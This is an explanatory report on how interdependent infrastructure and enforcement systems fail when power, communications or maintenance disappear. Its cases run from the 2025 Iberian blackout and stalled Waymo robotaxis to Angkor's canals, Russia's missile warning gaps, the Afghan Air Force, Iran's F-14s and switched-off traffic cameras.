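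With an average of four connections per node, the equations give these results for very large networks:

| Nodes that survive the initial failure | Still working at the end, single network | Still working at the end, pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | 0 |
| 30% | 9% | 0 |

The single network shrinks gradually and disappears only when p falls to 25%. The pair collapses when p falls to about 61%, much as the supplier networks in the previous section did when their links became slightly less reliable.

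Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few highly connected hubs can make two networks more fragile when they depend on each other. A single network with such hubs withstands random failures well because most failures miss the hubs. In a pair of interdependent networks, a hub may depend on a node in the other network that has only one or two connections, and the hub stops working as soon as that node is cut off.

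### When a connection helps

In Buldyrev's model, a link between the two networks can only spread failures, but real grids have communications because operators use them to prevent failures. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) presents a model that includes this benefit.

Their model also follows the physics of power more closely. When a line fails, its current shifts to parallel lines and may overload one of them hundreds of miles away. In the simulation, a control centre collects measurements every minute and relieves overloads by reducing supply or demand at the places it can still communicate with.

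Korkali and colleagues started from data on the Polish grid, which they represented as 2,383 nodes, and disabled 5% of the nodes at random. They then varied the share of nodes with a communications link, under three sets of assumptions:

- Communications equipment has reliable batteries and works through any power cut. More links reduced the damage.
- Communications equipment may fail when customers nearby lose power. More links still reduced the damage.
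- As in the second case, but a communications failure also shuts down all generation and demand at that node. More links increased the damage.

They considered the third case unrealistic because engineers design grids to avoid it. That is reasonable for data links, since a power station can usually run for a while without instructions. But a gas-fired station cannot run without gas, so the Texas loop was closer to the third case. Whether a connection makes a system safer seems to depend on whether each side can work for a time without the other.

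The simulated control centre also chooses the best possible response every minute, which may be too slow for a real emergency.

### How Spain and Portugal lost power

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, summarises the official investigation in *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The investigation found that the blackout had many causes, including oscillations on the grid, weak voltage control, and generators that disconnected in quick succession.

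Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to avoid damage. On the morning of 28 April 2025, the voltage in Spain was already fluctuating. According to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a transformer near Granada disconnected just before 12:32:58, followed by solar and wind plants elsewhere. By 12:33:18 Spain had lost about 2.5 gigawatts of generation. The voltage kept rising, more generators disconnected, and three seconds later the ordinary power lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Automatic systems in Spain and Portugal cut off customers, which is meant to correct a shortage of power and could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

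During the blackout on the Iberian Peninsula, no operator could have worked out what was happening and responded in 20 seconds. Grid staff had to switch some of the voltage-lowering equipment by hand, which was far too slow. *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, published by heise online, reports that the investigators want to automate such steps. Restarting the grid, by contrast, took people many hours.

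### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations can't start without electricity from outside, because they need it for pumps, fans and controls. A station that can start alone is called a black-start plant. Many are hydroelectric, since water drives the turbine by gravity and a battery or small diesel engine is enough to open the gates. Some gas turbines can also do it with their own starting engines. Operators then usually work in this order:

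1. Start a black-start plant and connect it to a nearby line.
2. Supply a few customers to keep the plant stable, and send power to a larger station so that it can start.
3. Add generation and customers in small steps, keeping them balanced. The result is an electrical island.
4. Match the island's frequency, voltage and timing to those of its neighbours, then connect them.
5. Reconnect the remaining customers as more stations start.

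After a blackout, nuclear plants need outside power early so they can cool their reactors without relying on emergency diesel generators, but they are slow to start producing power again.

Restoring power requires operators in control rooms, staff at the power stations, and crews who can drive to any substation that does not respond to commands. They all need telephones or radios that work in a blackout. Substations have batteries to operate their switches. If the batteries run flat before power returns, a crew may have to bring a generator to reconnect the substation.

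Restoring power is easier with a neighbour whose grid is working. Spain had two, France and Morocco, and by 13:35 operators had re-energised part of the French connection. Power Peak Digest reported that Spain also had eight islands running from black-start plants by 15:30. Portugal's only neighbour was Spain, so it had to begin alone, with two black-start plants. Industrial News' *Power being restored to Portugal and Spain* identifies them as the Tapada do Outeiro gas plant and the Castelo de Bode hydroelectric plant. Their first attempts failed. According to ENTSO-E (2025), one plant started successfully at 16:11, Spanish time, and the other at 17:26. A line from Spain came back at 18:36 and sped up the work. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, reports that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00.

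Some black-start units in Spain also failed at first, and several local distribution companies had trouble communicating with large customers. A black-start fault can stay hidden because a plant may produce power every day without anyone discovering that it can't start without the grid. According to Digital Substation, the investigation's final report calls for compulsory tests every three years. If a plant developed such a fault once in ten years on average (an invented rate), it would be unable to start about 14% of the time even with those tests, based on the formula for hidden faults.

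### Stalled cars in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described videos of several robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it has made the safest choice. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

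Waymo did not say how many requests it received or how long the cars waited, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose 20 employees each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they handle 40 a minute. At ten requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. If a blackout raises this to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 requests after half an hour. A car that sends a request then will wait 15 minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction.

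Stalled cars can also trap each other. A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff may then need to move particular cars first, which is hard if they deal with each car separately.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks. Extra staff cannot help a car that has lost its connection. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog, so it is unclear how much lost connections contributed.

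Waymo paused its service, told cars to pull over, and returned them to depots in waves. It then began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for first responders. The software change should mean fewer requests in the next blackout, but it relaxes a check that the company had introduced out of caution.

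An earthquake could cut power and communications over a wider area and also block roads. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman argued that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

### The end of 3G

A shared service can also disappear because its owner decides to end it. American phone companies shut down their 3G networks in 2022 to use the radio frequencies for newer services. AT&T ended its service that February, three years after announcing the date, and Verizon followed at the end of the year.

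Most people had already replaced their 3G phones, but burglar and fire alarms, medical alert buttons and some court-ordered ankle monitors also relied on 3G. Many of their owners didn't know this, and a technician often had to visit each device to fit a new radio. AT&T shut down its 3G network on schedule, although the alarm industry had asked the federal communications regulator in 2021 for a delay because the pandemic had kept technicians out of people's homes and a chip shortage had made new radios scarce.

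Spare 3G radios, unlike spares for an obsolete part, were useless after the shutdown because they had no network to connect to. Every device without a new radio lost its connection on the same day, however reliable it had been.

Three years is enough time to upgrade a network like the hypothetical one. If technicians could install four new radios a day on top of their ordinary repairs, they would finish all 500 posts in 125 working days. A city that found out only a month before the shutdown would lose most of its connections.

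### Batteries, generators and second links

Backup power lets each machine keep working for a while without the grid. Suppose every post in the invented network has a battery that lasts eight hours, and technicians test the batteries once a year. In the Iberian blackout, some areas waited up to 16 hours for power. In a cut that long, about 21 posts with dead batteries would stop at once, and the other 479 would stop around the eighth hour. A crew of ten technicians is easily large enough for the usual six failures a day, but if each technician needs an hour to deliver and connect a portable generator, the crew could reach only 80 posts in those eight hours.

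The mobile network may stop sooner, since many masts have only a few hours of battery power. A camera can store its pictures and send them later, so a short break in communications does little harm. But a ticket gate that has to check each passenger's account online needs a working connection every time someone uses it.

Generators run for longer than batteries, but they need fuel. Fuel deliveries depend on passable roads and on depots whose pumps also need electricity. A supplier may have promised the same tanker to several customers, assuming they would never all need it on the same day. Generators can also have hidden faults, and running one for ten minutes a month may not show whether it can carry a full load for two days.

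A second communications link helps only if it keeps working when the first fails. Two phone companies may rent space on the same mast or run their cables through the same trench, so one fault can cut off both. A satellite link avoids the local mast and cables, but the equipment on site still needs power. To find out what two links share, the owner has to trace both routes, or switch off the mains at a few sites for a day and see what stops working.

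## Historical systems that lost their maintenance

Backup batteries and generators cover a loss of support that lasts hours or days. The canals of Angkor, the Soviet missile warning system, the Afghan Air Force and Iran's F-14 fighters lost support for years, and in some cases for good. All four needed skilled upkeep, though none is strictly an automated control system, since canals have no sensors and fighters have pilots. The warning system comes closest because it detects missile launches automatically, but officers judge whether an alarm is real. The questions for each are what support disappeared, what failed first, how long the rest lasted and whether anybody restored it.

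### The canals of Angkor

Angkor, in present-day Cambodia, was the capital of the Khmer kingdom for most of the time between the 9th and 15th centuries. By the 13th century it covered about 1,000 square kilometres, more than any other city in the world. Over some 600 years, its people built canals, embankments, moats and reservoirs to store water, irrigate fields and protect the centre from floods. Water flowed downhill through this network without daily direction, but people had to clear the silt and mend the banks.

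Two long droughts struck the region in the mid-14th and early 15th centuries, with unusually heavy monsoons in between. To find out whether floods could have broken the network, Penny, Zachreson and colleagues (2018), in *The demise of Angkor*, turned archaeological maps of up to 1,200 square kilometres into a computer model. It has 1,013 links, mainly canals, and 617 nodes, such as junctions, reservoirs and temple moats. At each junction, water divides in proportion to the size of the channels leading out of it. The simulation then works like this:

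1. A flood adds a random amount of extra water to each channel.
2. Where the water flows faster than a set limit, it erodes the channel and makes it larger.
3. The larger channel draws more water from its junction, so neighbouring channels get less.
4. Where the water flows slower than another limit, it drops silt and the channel shrinks.
5. The computer repeats steps 2 to 4 with the new channel sizes until the flow settles.

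Suppose a junction splits water equally between two canals of the same size. If a flood doubles the size of one, that canal takes two-thirds of the water. If silt then halves the size of the other, the larger canal takes 80%, and the fields along the smaller one get too little water even after the flood has passed.

Small floods did little damage in the model. Above a critical size, erosion and silting reinforced each other and the damage spread from junction to junction, in a cascade like those in power and communications networks. The damage was worst near the places where canals took water from the rivers. Further downstream, channels with too much water often rejoined channels with too little, so the differences partly cancelled out.

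Field evidence fits this pattern. The Siem Reap canal cut its bed as much as eight metres below the surrounding land and seems to have captured most of the Puok River's water. Radiocarbon dating puts this most probably around 1350, though the possible range is more than a century wide.

The model shows only that such a collapse was possible. Nobody can measure how easily Angkor's canals eroded or silted up, so the researchers tried the whole range of possible limits for erosion and silting. Their map also combines works from several centuries, and some of these may have gone out of use before the floods. The model doesn't simulate repairs separately. It includes people's ability to intervene as one of many influences on the erosion and silting limits, along with soil and vegetation, so it can't show whether a well-maintained network would have survived.

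### Did the maintainers leave first?

A year later, some of the same researchers found evidence that the city centre had begun to decline before the canals failed (Penny, Hall and colleagues, 2019, *Geoarchaeological evidence from Angkor, Cambodia, reveals a gradual decline*). They drilled into the mud of the moat around Angkor Thom, the walled citadel at the city's centre. Pollen, charcoal and soil in the mud showed how intensively people had used the land nearby. Land use fell steadily from about 1316, three or four decades before the most likely date of the erosion on the Siem Reap canal. By the end of the 14th century, swamp plants had overgrown the southern moat, so maintenance there had presumably stopped.

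Penny and colleagues therefore suggested that the waterworks may have failed because the ruling class, who organised their upkeep, had already left. The usual account is that the ruling class left because the waterworks failed. The earlier model offers some indirect support for their suggestion, since the centre was emptying early even though the model shows less flood damage there than in the north and west.

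The evidence comes from one part of the city. The team analysed only one of its four cores in detail, and several of the radiocarbon dates were out of order. But the two papers are compatible, because floods could have destroyed a network that had too few people left to repair it.

Historians have proposed many other causes for Angkor's decline. Forces from Ayutthaya, in present-day Thailand, occupied the city in 1431, but if the decline began around 1316, this was more than a century too late to have started it. Sea trade may have drawn the court towards the Mekong. Historians have also suggested extravagant temple building, changes in religion, and epidemics. Penny and colleagues considered none of these causes decisive.

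### Tainter's theory of rising costs

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter offered a general explanation that might apply to Angkor. Societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists and public works, which all need continuing support. People usually adopt the most rewarding solutions first, so later ones bring less benefit for the same effort. Eventually, upkeep takes so many resources that few are left for emergencies, and many people may find it easier to abandon part of the system than to keep supporting it.

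Suppose a city has 1,000 canal workers and each canal needs ten of them permanently. With 50 canals, the city has 500 workers free to repair flood damage, but with 90 it has only 100. Both networks run equally well in a normal year, but if a flood creates work for 300 people, only the smaller network can recover before the next season. The FAA has a similar problem because it spends most of its equipment budget on old systems.

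Some of Angkor's history fits Tainter's argument. Its water network had reached nearly its full extent by the end of the 11th century, and later builders mostly filled in and altered what was there. But Tainter's main cases were the Western Roman Empire, the Classic Maya and the Chaco society of the American Southwest, and nobody knows what share of its labour Angkor spent on its canals or whether that share was rising.

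Critics say the theory is hard to test because, without a measure of complexity and its benefits, a historian can describe almost any failed society as one whose costs had grown too high. The archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, who edited *Questioning Collapse* (2009), objected to the word "collapse" because people often move or reorganise and keep much of their culture. The Khmer court moved to the region around Phnom Penh, and substantial building continued at Angkor into the 16th century.

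Rising costs do not always lead to collapse. Tainter himself later wrote about the Byzantine Empire, which lost its richest provinces in the 7th century and survived with a simpler army and administration.

### Russia's missile warning system

The Soviet Union used satellites and radars to watch for a nuclear attack. The satellites could detect the hot exhaust of missiles soon after launch, giving nearly half an hour's warning of a missile from the United States. The radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave perhaps half as much warning.

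The system depended on people. Hendrickx's *EKS* describes how the setting sun could blind the satellites. This caused an alarm in September 1983 that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, recognised as false.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, several of its early-warning radars were left in foreign countries. They still worked, but Russia needed other governments' permission to use them. Latvia wanted its station at Skrunda closed. An American demolition firm blew up an unfinished radar there in 1995, and Russia switched off the working one in 1998. Russia stopped using two radars in Ukraine in 2009 and gave up one in Azerbaijan in 2012 after the two countries failed to agree on the rent.

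Money was also short. According to the Nautilus Institute, most of the warning satellites were at or near the end of their working lives. About a decade after the break-up, Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, concluded in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) that the remaining system could probably detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect single launches.

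### The satellite gap

No technician can visit a satellite in such a high orbit, so maintaining the constellation means launching replacements. If launches are regular, the number of working satellites settles at:

working satellites = launches per year × working life in years

If an operator launches one satellite a year and each lasts five years, five satellites work at a time. If launches stop, the last satellite fails about five years later.

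Hendrickx explains that Russia kept launching the old designs until the early 2010s, largely from a stockpile of Soviet hardware. The stockpile was in effect a last-time buy. Russia had expected to launch the first satellite of the replacement series, Tundra, in 2009, but the date slipped repeatedly.

By one account, Russia's last two old warning satellites stopped working in the autumn of 2014. But Business Insider, citing the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that they went offline in January 2015, after outliving their expected five to seven years and working only a few hours a day. The first Tundra satellite went up on 17 November 2015, so Russia had no working warning satellites for at least ten months and perhaps more than a year. Full coverage took longer because one new satellite could not provide continuous coverage.

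Russia's radars still worked during the gap, and its planners had never depended on satellites alone. But losing the satellites removed the earliest warning, which would have left the country's leaders less time to check an alarm.

When its economy recovered, Russia had the money to rebuild, and it built a new generation of radars, called Voronezh, on its own territory. RussianSpaceWeb's *Design and operation of the EKS Kupol system* explains that the new radars and satellites together could fill the gaps left by the break-up of the Soviet Union.

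The satellite network has recovered only partly. Russia launched six Tundra satellites between November 2015 and November 2022, and the first two each lasted about five years. It launched none in 2023, when four were still working. Multiplying the launch rate of six in seven years by a five-year lifespan gives 4.3, almost the same number. Four may be enough for adequate coverage, but the full design calls for ten, and keeping ten in service would take two launches a year.

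### The Afghan Air Force

Russia had lost money and territory but still had engineers who could design a replacement, whereas the Afghan Air Force depended on foreigners even for routine repairs.

In January 2021, SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, issued a classified report on Afghan military aviation, on which the United States had spent more than $8.5 billion since 2010. According to the public version, *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), Afghans did 95% of the maintenance on the Russian-made Mi-17 helicopter in 2020, 40% on two types of light plane, and 30% or less on the other four types. Contractors did all the maintenance on the American UH-60 Black Hawk helicopter, although the Afghan air force had 152 people assigned to Black Hawk maintenance jobs in September 2019.

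The Black Hawks were replacing the Mi-17s, which Afghans already knew how to repair. American advisers had expected Afghans to take over all Mi-17 maintenance by 2019. But Russia had annexed Crimea, American politicians objected to buying Russian equipment, and spare parts had become hard to get. Switching helicopters delayed the air force's self-sufficiency until at least 2030, according to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023).

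Many of the contractors were supposed to teach Afghan mechanics as well as repair aircraft, but they concentrated on repairs because commanders needed the aircraft for combat. A basic course that normally takes about 900 hours lasted 600, with the rest postponed to a later stage. Using experts this way makes more aircraft available in the short term, but fewer after the experts leave, because local mechanics have had less training.

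### The contractors depart

In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its contractors as well as its troops from Afghanistan. In January 2021 a report by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) recommended a plan for maintaining Afghan military aircraft without the contractors, and the three military commands that replied accepted the recommendation. Yet when the contractors left in May and June 2021, the Afghans had no adequate substitute.

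The effect appeared within weeks. The AC-208, a light attack plane, was ready to fly about 93% of the time in April and May but 63% in June, according to *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021). Readiness of the Black Hawks fell to 39%, about half its level in the two previous months, according to SIGAR's quarterly report (2021). Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, told SIGAR that "in a matter of months" 60% of the Black Hawks could no longer fly.

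Contractors still advised Afghan mechanics by video, and aircraft that needed major repairs went abroad. At the end of June, 25 helicopters were in foreign workshops. The Afghans also lost track of their supplies, including spare parts. American-funded contractors had controlled the inventory software, partly because of concern about corruption, and once they left, Afghan staff had almost no access to its records.

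In a passage quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog*, SIGAR blamed the drop on the contractors' departure combined with two other problems. The air force was flying more because the Taliban were advancing, and all its aircraft types were at least 25% past their recommended maintenance intervals.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two causes combine. If a helicopter flies for 60 days between faults and each repair takes 15 days, its availability is 80%. Heavier use might cut the 60 days to 40, which would lower availability to 73%. If instead the contractors leave and repairs take 60 days, availability falls to 50%. Both changes together lower it to 40%.

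### How much did maintenance matter to the collapse?

The Afghan government fell on 15 August 2021, about two months after the contractors left. The loss of maintenance is a plausible cause because the army depended heavily on aircraft to supply its isolated bases, as the Taliban threatened the roads. Soldiers ran out of ammunition, and some of the wounded died because no helicopter came for them. An Air University article based on SIGAR's work called the contractors' departure the last straw after a long series of other causes.

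But the security forces were already losing ground while the contractors were still there. The army abandoned 200 checkpoints in Kandahar in December 2020. American airstrikes had fallen from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and Afghan aircraft could not make up the difference.

Many soldiers had also lost the will to fight. Some had gone months without pay, and few wanted to die for a government they considered corrupt. President Ashraf Ghani kept replacing commanders, often with loyalists. Most districts changed hands through negotiated surrenders, not battles. SIGAR's 2023 report lists six short-term causes of the collapse, beginning with the American decision to withdraw and its effect on morale, and eight longer-term ones. Its evidence is weakened by its heavy reliance on former Afghan officials, who had reason to blame Washington, because the Defense and State Departments mostly refused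 to answer questions.

Poor maintenance and poor morale also made each other worse. A soldier who has seen no supply helicopter for weeks has good reason to surrender, and each surrendered base gives the air force more fighting to do elsewhere.

The Afghan air force still had working aircraft when the state collapsed, although the loss of maintenance probably hastened the defeat. Defense One (2022) reported that hundreds of air force personnel flew dozens of aircraft to Uzbekistan and Tajikistan as the Taliban closed in on Kabul. The Taliban have since flown some of the aircraft left behind.

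### Iran's F-14s

Iran ordered 80 F-14 fighters from the American manufacturer Grumman in the 1970s and received 79 before the 1979 revolution. American technicians then went home, and the United States stopped supplying spare parts. The new government dismissed or imprisoned many air force officers. When Iraq invaded in September 1980, the Iranian government had to release some pilots from prison to fight.

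Iran's F-14s flew throughout the eight-year war, although the F-14 was one of the most complicated fighters of its time and many foreign observers had expected them to stop flying quickly. Their radar could detect other aircraft more than 100 miles away, so Iran often used them to watch the sky and direct simpler fighters.

The air force had technicians trained before the revolution, a stock of American parts and dozens of identical aircraft to cannibalise. It could also choose where to use scarce parts, for example by giving the best radars to the aircraft that guarded oil terminals.

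Iran's agents bought or stole other parts abroad. In 1985 American investigators broke up a ring that had smuggled F-14 parts to Iran and included a sailor on the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, which created a large surplus of parts that Iran wanted. The Pentagon had many of the retired aircraft shredded, and Congress banned the sale of F-14 parts in 2008.

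Iranian workshops overhauled the aircraft and made some replacement parts. As the F-14's American Phoenix missiles ran short, engineers adapted the Hawk, an American ground-launched missile, for use on the aircraft. They later produced the Fakour-90, which closely resembles the Phoenix. Most claims about local manufacture come from the Iranian government or its media, so outsiders can't easily tell how many parts Iran made and how many it smuggled.

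### Counting the survivors

Estimates of how many F-14s could fly have always varied. The Pentagon reportedly put the number at 15 to 20 in 1984, but about 25 were said to have flown over Tehran in a parade the following February. Later estimates include:

- 44 aircraft in 2009, from the magazine *Combat Aircraft*
- 19 operational in January 2013, from *Aviation Week*
- 28 in service in 2014, from FlightGlobal

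The published counts were based on limited information and may not have measured the same thing, so the fleet probably did not shrink by more than half in four years and then grow by half in one. An aircraft can be listed in the inventory while it waits years for an engine, and one that flies in a parade may have no working radar.

If between 19 and 28 of Iran's original 79 F-14s were usable after about 35 years, the fleet shrank by 3 to 4% a year. The hypothetical camera network shrinks about as fast once its spare control boards run out. Iran also lost F-14s in combat and crashes, so the shortage of parts alone probably caused a smaller annual loss.

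Iran's F-14s lasted, but Iran could not keep them competitive with newer fighters. In June 2025 Israel released video of its strikes on some of them parked in Tehran. Reliable counts of the remaining F-14s are hard to find.

### What four chosen cases can show

These examples overrepresent dramatic failures, because historians and investigators pay more attention to them than to systems that shrink slowly or that somebody quietly repairs. Suppose 100 systems lose their maintenance, of which 10 collapse and 90 decline gradually or recover. If historians write about nine of the collapses and nine of the others, readers might conclude that half of such systems collapse, when the true share is 10%.

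Anuradhapura, Sri Lanka's old capital, helps balance the example of Angkor. According to *From village to state, and back again*, the city thrived for almost 1,500 years in a difficult environment. After it declined, cities on the island repeatedly emptied and new ones grew. A history of only Anuradhapura's last years would leave out the centuries in which people kept it going. Iran's F-14s, which are famous for lasting so long, may instead make systems seem more durable than they usually are.

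These four cases show that an aircraft fleet can lose half its readiness in a month or keep flying for decades without its manufacturer's support. They also show the order of events where the dates are good enough, though the dates for Angkor barely are. They can't show how often a system collapses after losing its maintenance.

The cause is harder to identify because war or political upheaval accompanied the loss of maintenance in every case. The contrast between Iran and Afghanistan suggests that local technicians matter a lot. But Iran also had oil revenue, an aircraft repair industry and a government that survived, so technicians don't explain the whole difference.

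| System | Support lost | What failed first | How long the rest lasted | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angkor's canals | Probably the officials and workers who organised upkeep, from the early 1300s | Probably the main canals near the rivers, around 1350 | People still lived and built there in the 1500s | Never as a whole; modern crews have repaired parts |
| Soviet warning system | Foreign radar sites, money and new satellites, after 1991 | Radar coverage in the 1990s, then all satellites by January 2015 | Radars inside Russia kept working | New radars, and new satellites from November 2015, though fewer than planned |
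| Afghan Air Force | Foreign maintenance contractors, in May and June 2021 | Readiness of five of its seven aircraft types, in June | About two months, until the government fell | None under the old government; the Taliban fly some aircraft |
| Iran's F-14s | American technicians, parts and missiles, from 1979 | Aircraft without spares, which became a source of parts | More than 40 years, in falling numbers | Partial, through smuggled and locally made parts |

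## What happens to a rule when its enforcement machine fails

When a speed camera breaks, the speed limit still applies, but speeding drivers no longer get fines. The camera is fail-open, meaning that it lets everything through when it fails. An electronic lock that jams shut blocks everyone, including people the rule allows through, so it is called fail-closed.

The two kinds of failure harm different people. When a speed camera stops issuing fines, drivers in a hurry benefit and pedestrians bear the extra risk. When a lock won't release, it harms people who are allowed through, such as a nurse who can't get into a medicine store or anyone trapped behind the door in a fire. Designers can sometimes reduce this harm by making a door that stays locked from the outside in a power cut but still opens from the inside with a mechanical handle. Speed cameras offer no such compromise, because a city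 is unlikely to close a road whenever its camera breaks.

In July 2025 many Dutch speed cameras stopped enforcing the speed limit, although nothing was wrong with the cameras themselves. Dutch prosecutors had disconnected their computer systems from the internet on 17 July because hackers had probably exploited a weakness in their login software, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Public Prosecution Service may remain disrupted for the coming weeks* (2025). This took dozens of cameras on motorways and provincial roads offline, according to Dutch News' *Speed cameras forced offline by prosecution service cyberattack* (2025). On 4 August the prosecution service decided to reconnect its systems in phases (Netherlands Public Prosecution Service, 2025).

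### Deterrence with a third of the cameras dead

Suppose a working post in the invented network detects 90% of offences, and a repair backlog leaves 67% of the posts working. The average detection rate is 0.90 × 0.67, or about 60%. A driver who doesn't know which posts are broken faces a 60% chance of a fine at each one, while a driver who knows faces a 90% chance at the 335 working posts and almost none at the other 165.

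If the fine is $100, the first driver expects to pay $60 for speeding past any post. The second expects to pay $90 at a working post and nothing at a dead one. If drivers compare only the expected fine with what speeding is worth to them, they behave like this:

| Value of speeding to the driver | Driver who knows only the average | Driver who knows which posts are dead |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $60 | Obeys at all 500 posts | Obeys at 335 posts |
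| $60 to $90 | Speeds everywhere | Obeys at 335 posts |
| More than $90 | Speeds everywhere | Speeds everywhere |

Secrecy therefore preserves deterrence if most drivers are in the first row. That seems likely, because few people gain $60 by speeding past a camera.

However, regular drivers can work out which posts are dead. Someone who speeds past a post and never receives a fine has either passed a dead post (33%) or escaped a fine at a working one (0.67 × 0.10, or 6.7%). The chance that the post is dead is therefore 33 ÷ 39.7, or 83%. After a second offence without a fine at the same post, it rises to 98%. The more reliably the working cameras catch speeders, the faster drivers can identify the broken ones and tell other people.

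Secrecy also delays repairs. According to NL Times' *Some speed cameras not working due to hack at Public Prosecutor*, the Dutch prosecutors would not say how many cameras were off or where they were. The secrecy made sense for deterrence, but it meant that people living beside a disabled camera had no reason to complain. In the United States, the public learned how many border cameras were broken only from a leaked memo.

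An operator could publish the share of cameras working each month, give auditors the full list, and disclose the location of each broken camera only after repairing it. Drivers would learn the overall share, which would weaken deterrence a little, but a council could no longer leave a third of its cameras broken for years without being questioned.

### Cities that switched their cameras off

Several American cities have switched off their red-light cameras, which photograph cars that enter a junction after the light turns red. Their experience shows what can happen when drivers know enforcement has stopped.

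The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, compared 14 large cities that ended their red light camera programmes between 2010 and 2014 with 29 cities in the same regions that kept theirs. *Turning off red light cameras costs lives, new research shows* (2016) reports that in the cities that ended their programmes, the rate of fatal crashes caused by running red lights was 30% higher than it would have been with the cameras on. The rate of all fatal crashes at junctions with signals was 16% higher, which the institute calculated as 63 deaths. The full study is Hu and Cicchino's *Effects of turning on and off red light cameras on fatal crashes* (2017).

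The economists Gallagher and Fisher (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks*, reached a less favourable view of the cameras. They studied Houston, which had cameras at 66 junctions until voters narrowly banned them in November 2010. The city switched them off immediately, apart from a brief return in 2011 during a contract dispute. Gallagher and Fisher used police records of accidents from 2003 to 2014 to compare changes at the camera junctions with changes at similar Houston junctions that had never had cameras. After the switch-off:

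- angle collisions, in which one car typically hits the side of another, rose by 26%
- all other collisions, such as rear-end crashes, fell by 18%
- total collisions fell by 3%, which could easily be chance

They attribute the second result to how drivers respond to a camera. A driver who sees the light turn yellow may brake hard to avoid a fine, and the car behind may not stop in time. Angle collisions are more dangerous on average, but there were about half as many, and the researchers found no evidence that the cameras had reduced injuries. Morel (2020) reports in *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras* that the published version of the study gives nearly the same results. Texas banned red-light cameras in 2019.

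### Why the two studies disagree

IIHS counted fatal crashes across whole cities, while Gallagher and Fisher counted all collisions near particular junctions. Houston's camera junctions had about two deaths a year, both before and after the switch-off. A 16% rise would have meant roughly one more death every three years, too small a change to detect in four years of data. Deaths could therefore have risen while total collisions stayed the same.

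Gallagher and Fisher's main criticism of earlier research is that cities put cameras where many crashes have recently happened. Crashes at such places tend to fall anyway, because an unusually bad year is often followed by a more ordinary one. Houston seems to have chosen its junctions largely on their record in 2003. In San Antonio, which never had cameras, crashes at the 66 most dangerous junctions of 2003 also fell by about half by 2010. This is a serious problem for studies that compare a junction before and after it gets a camera, but a smaller one for the IIHS comparison of whole cities.

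That comparison has its own weakness, because cities that gave up their cameras may have differed from those that kept them in other ways that affected road deaths. The Houston referendum was closer to an experiment because the result was unexpected and both the mayor's office and the police had opposed the ban.

The choice of comparison group could also affect the Houston results. Gallagher and Fisher were concerned that drivers avoiding the cameras had moved traffic and crashes to other junctions, which would make the cameras look more useful than they were. But if cameras make drivers more careful across a whole city, removing them would also make junctions without cameras more dangerous, and the comparison would understate the harm. Gallagher and Fisher also ran the analysis against camera junctions in Dallas, where the cameras stayed on. Angle collisions in Houston then showed almost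 no change, so the estimated benefit of the cameras was even smaller.

IIHS has better evidence on deaths because its research covers more cities, while the Houston study better separates the cameras' effect from other causes. Neither is enough to decide whether red-light cameras are worth having. Gallagher and Fisher's central estimates suggest that Houston's programme did more harm than good, but the margin of error is wide enough that it may have been worthwhile. Newer cars may also change the balance, because automatic braking greatly reduces the rear-end crashes that cameras seem to cause, according to IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras*.

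Cameras have a clearer effect on whether drivers obey red lights. Gallagher and Fisher cite observations of drivers in other cities, where red-light running fell by 67% in the eight months after cameras were installed. Within a year of the cameras' removal, drivers were running red lights about as often as before installation.

### The Gaza barrier

Israel's barrier along the Gaza border combined a fence and an underground wall with radar, cameras, other sensors and remote-controlled weapons. It ran about 40 miles and cost $1.1 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*. On 7 October 2023, thousands of fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, broke through or flew over it. They killed about 1,200 people and took roughly 250 hostages.

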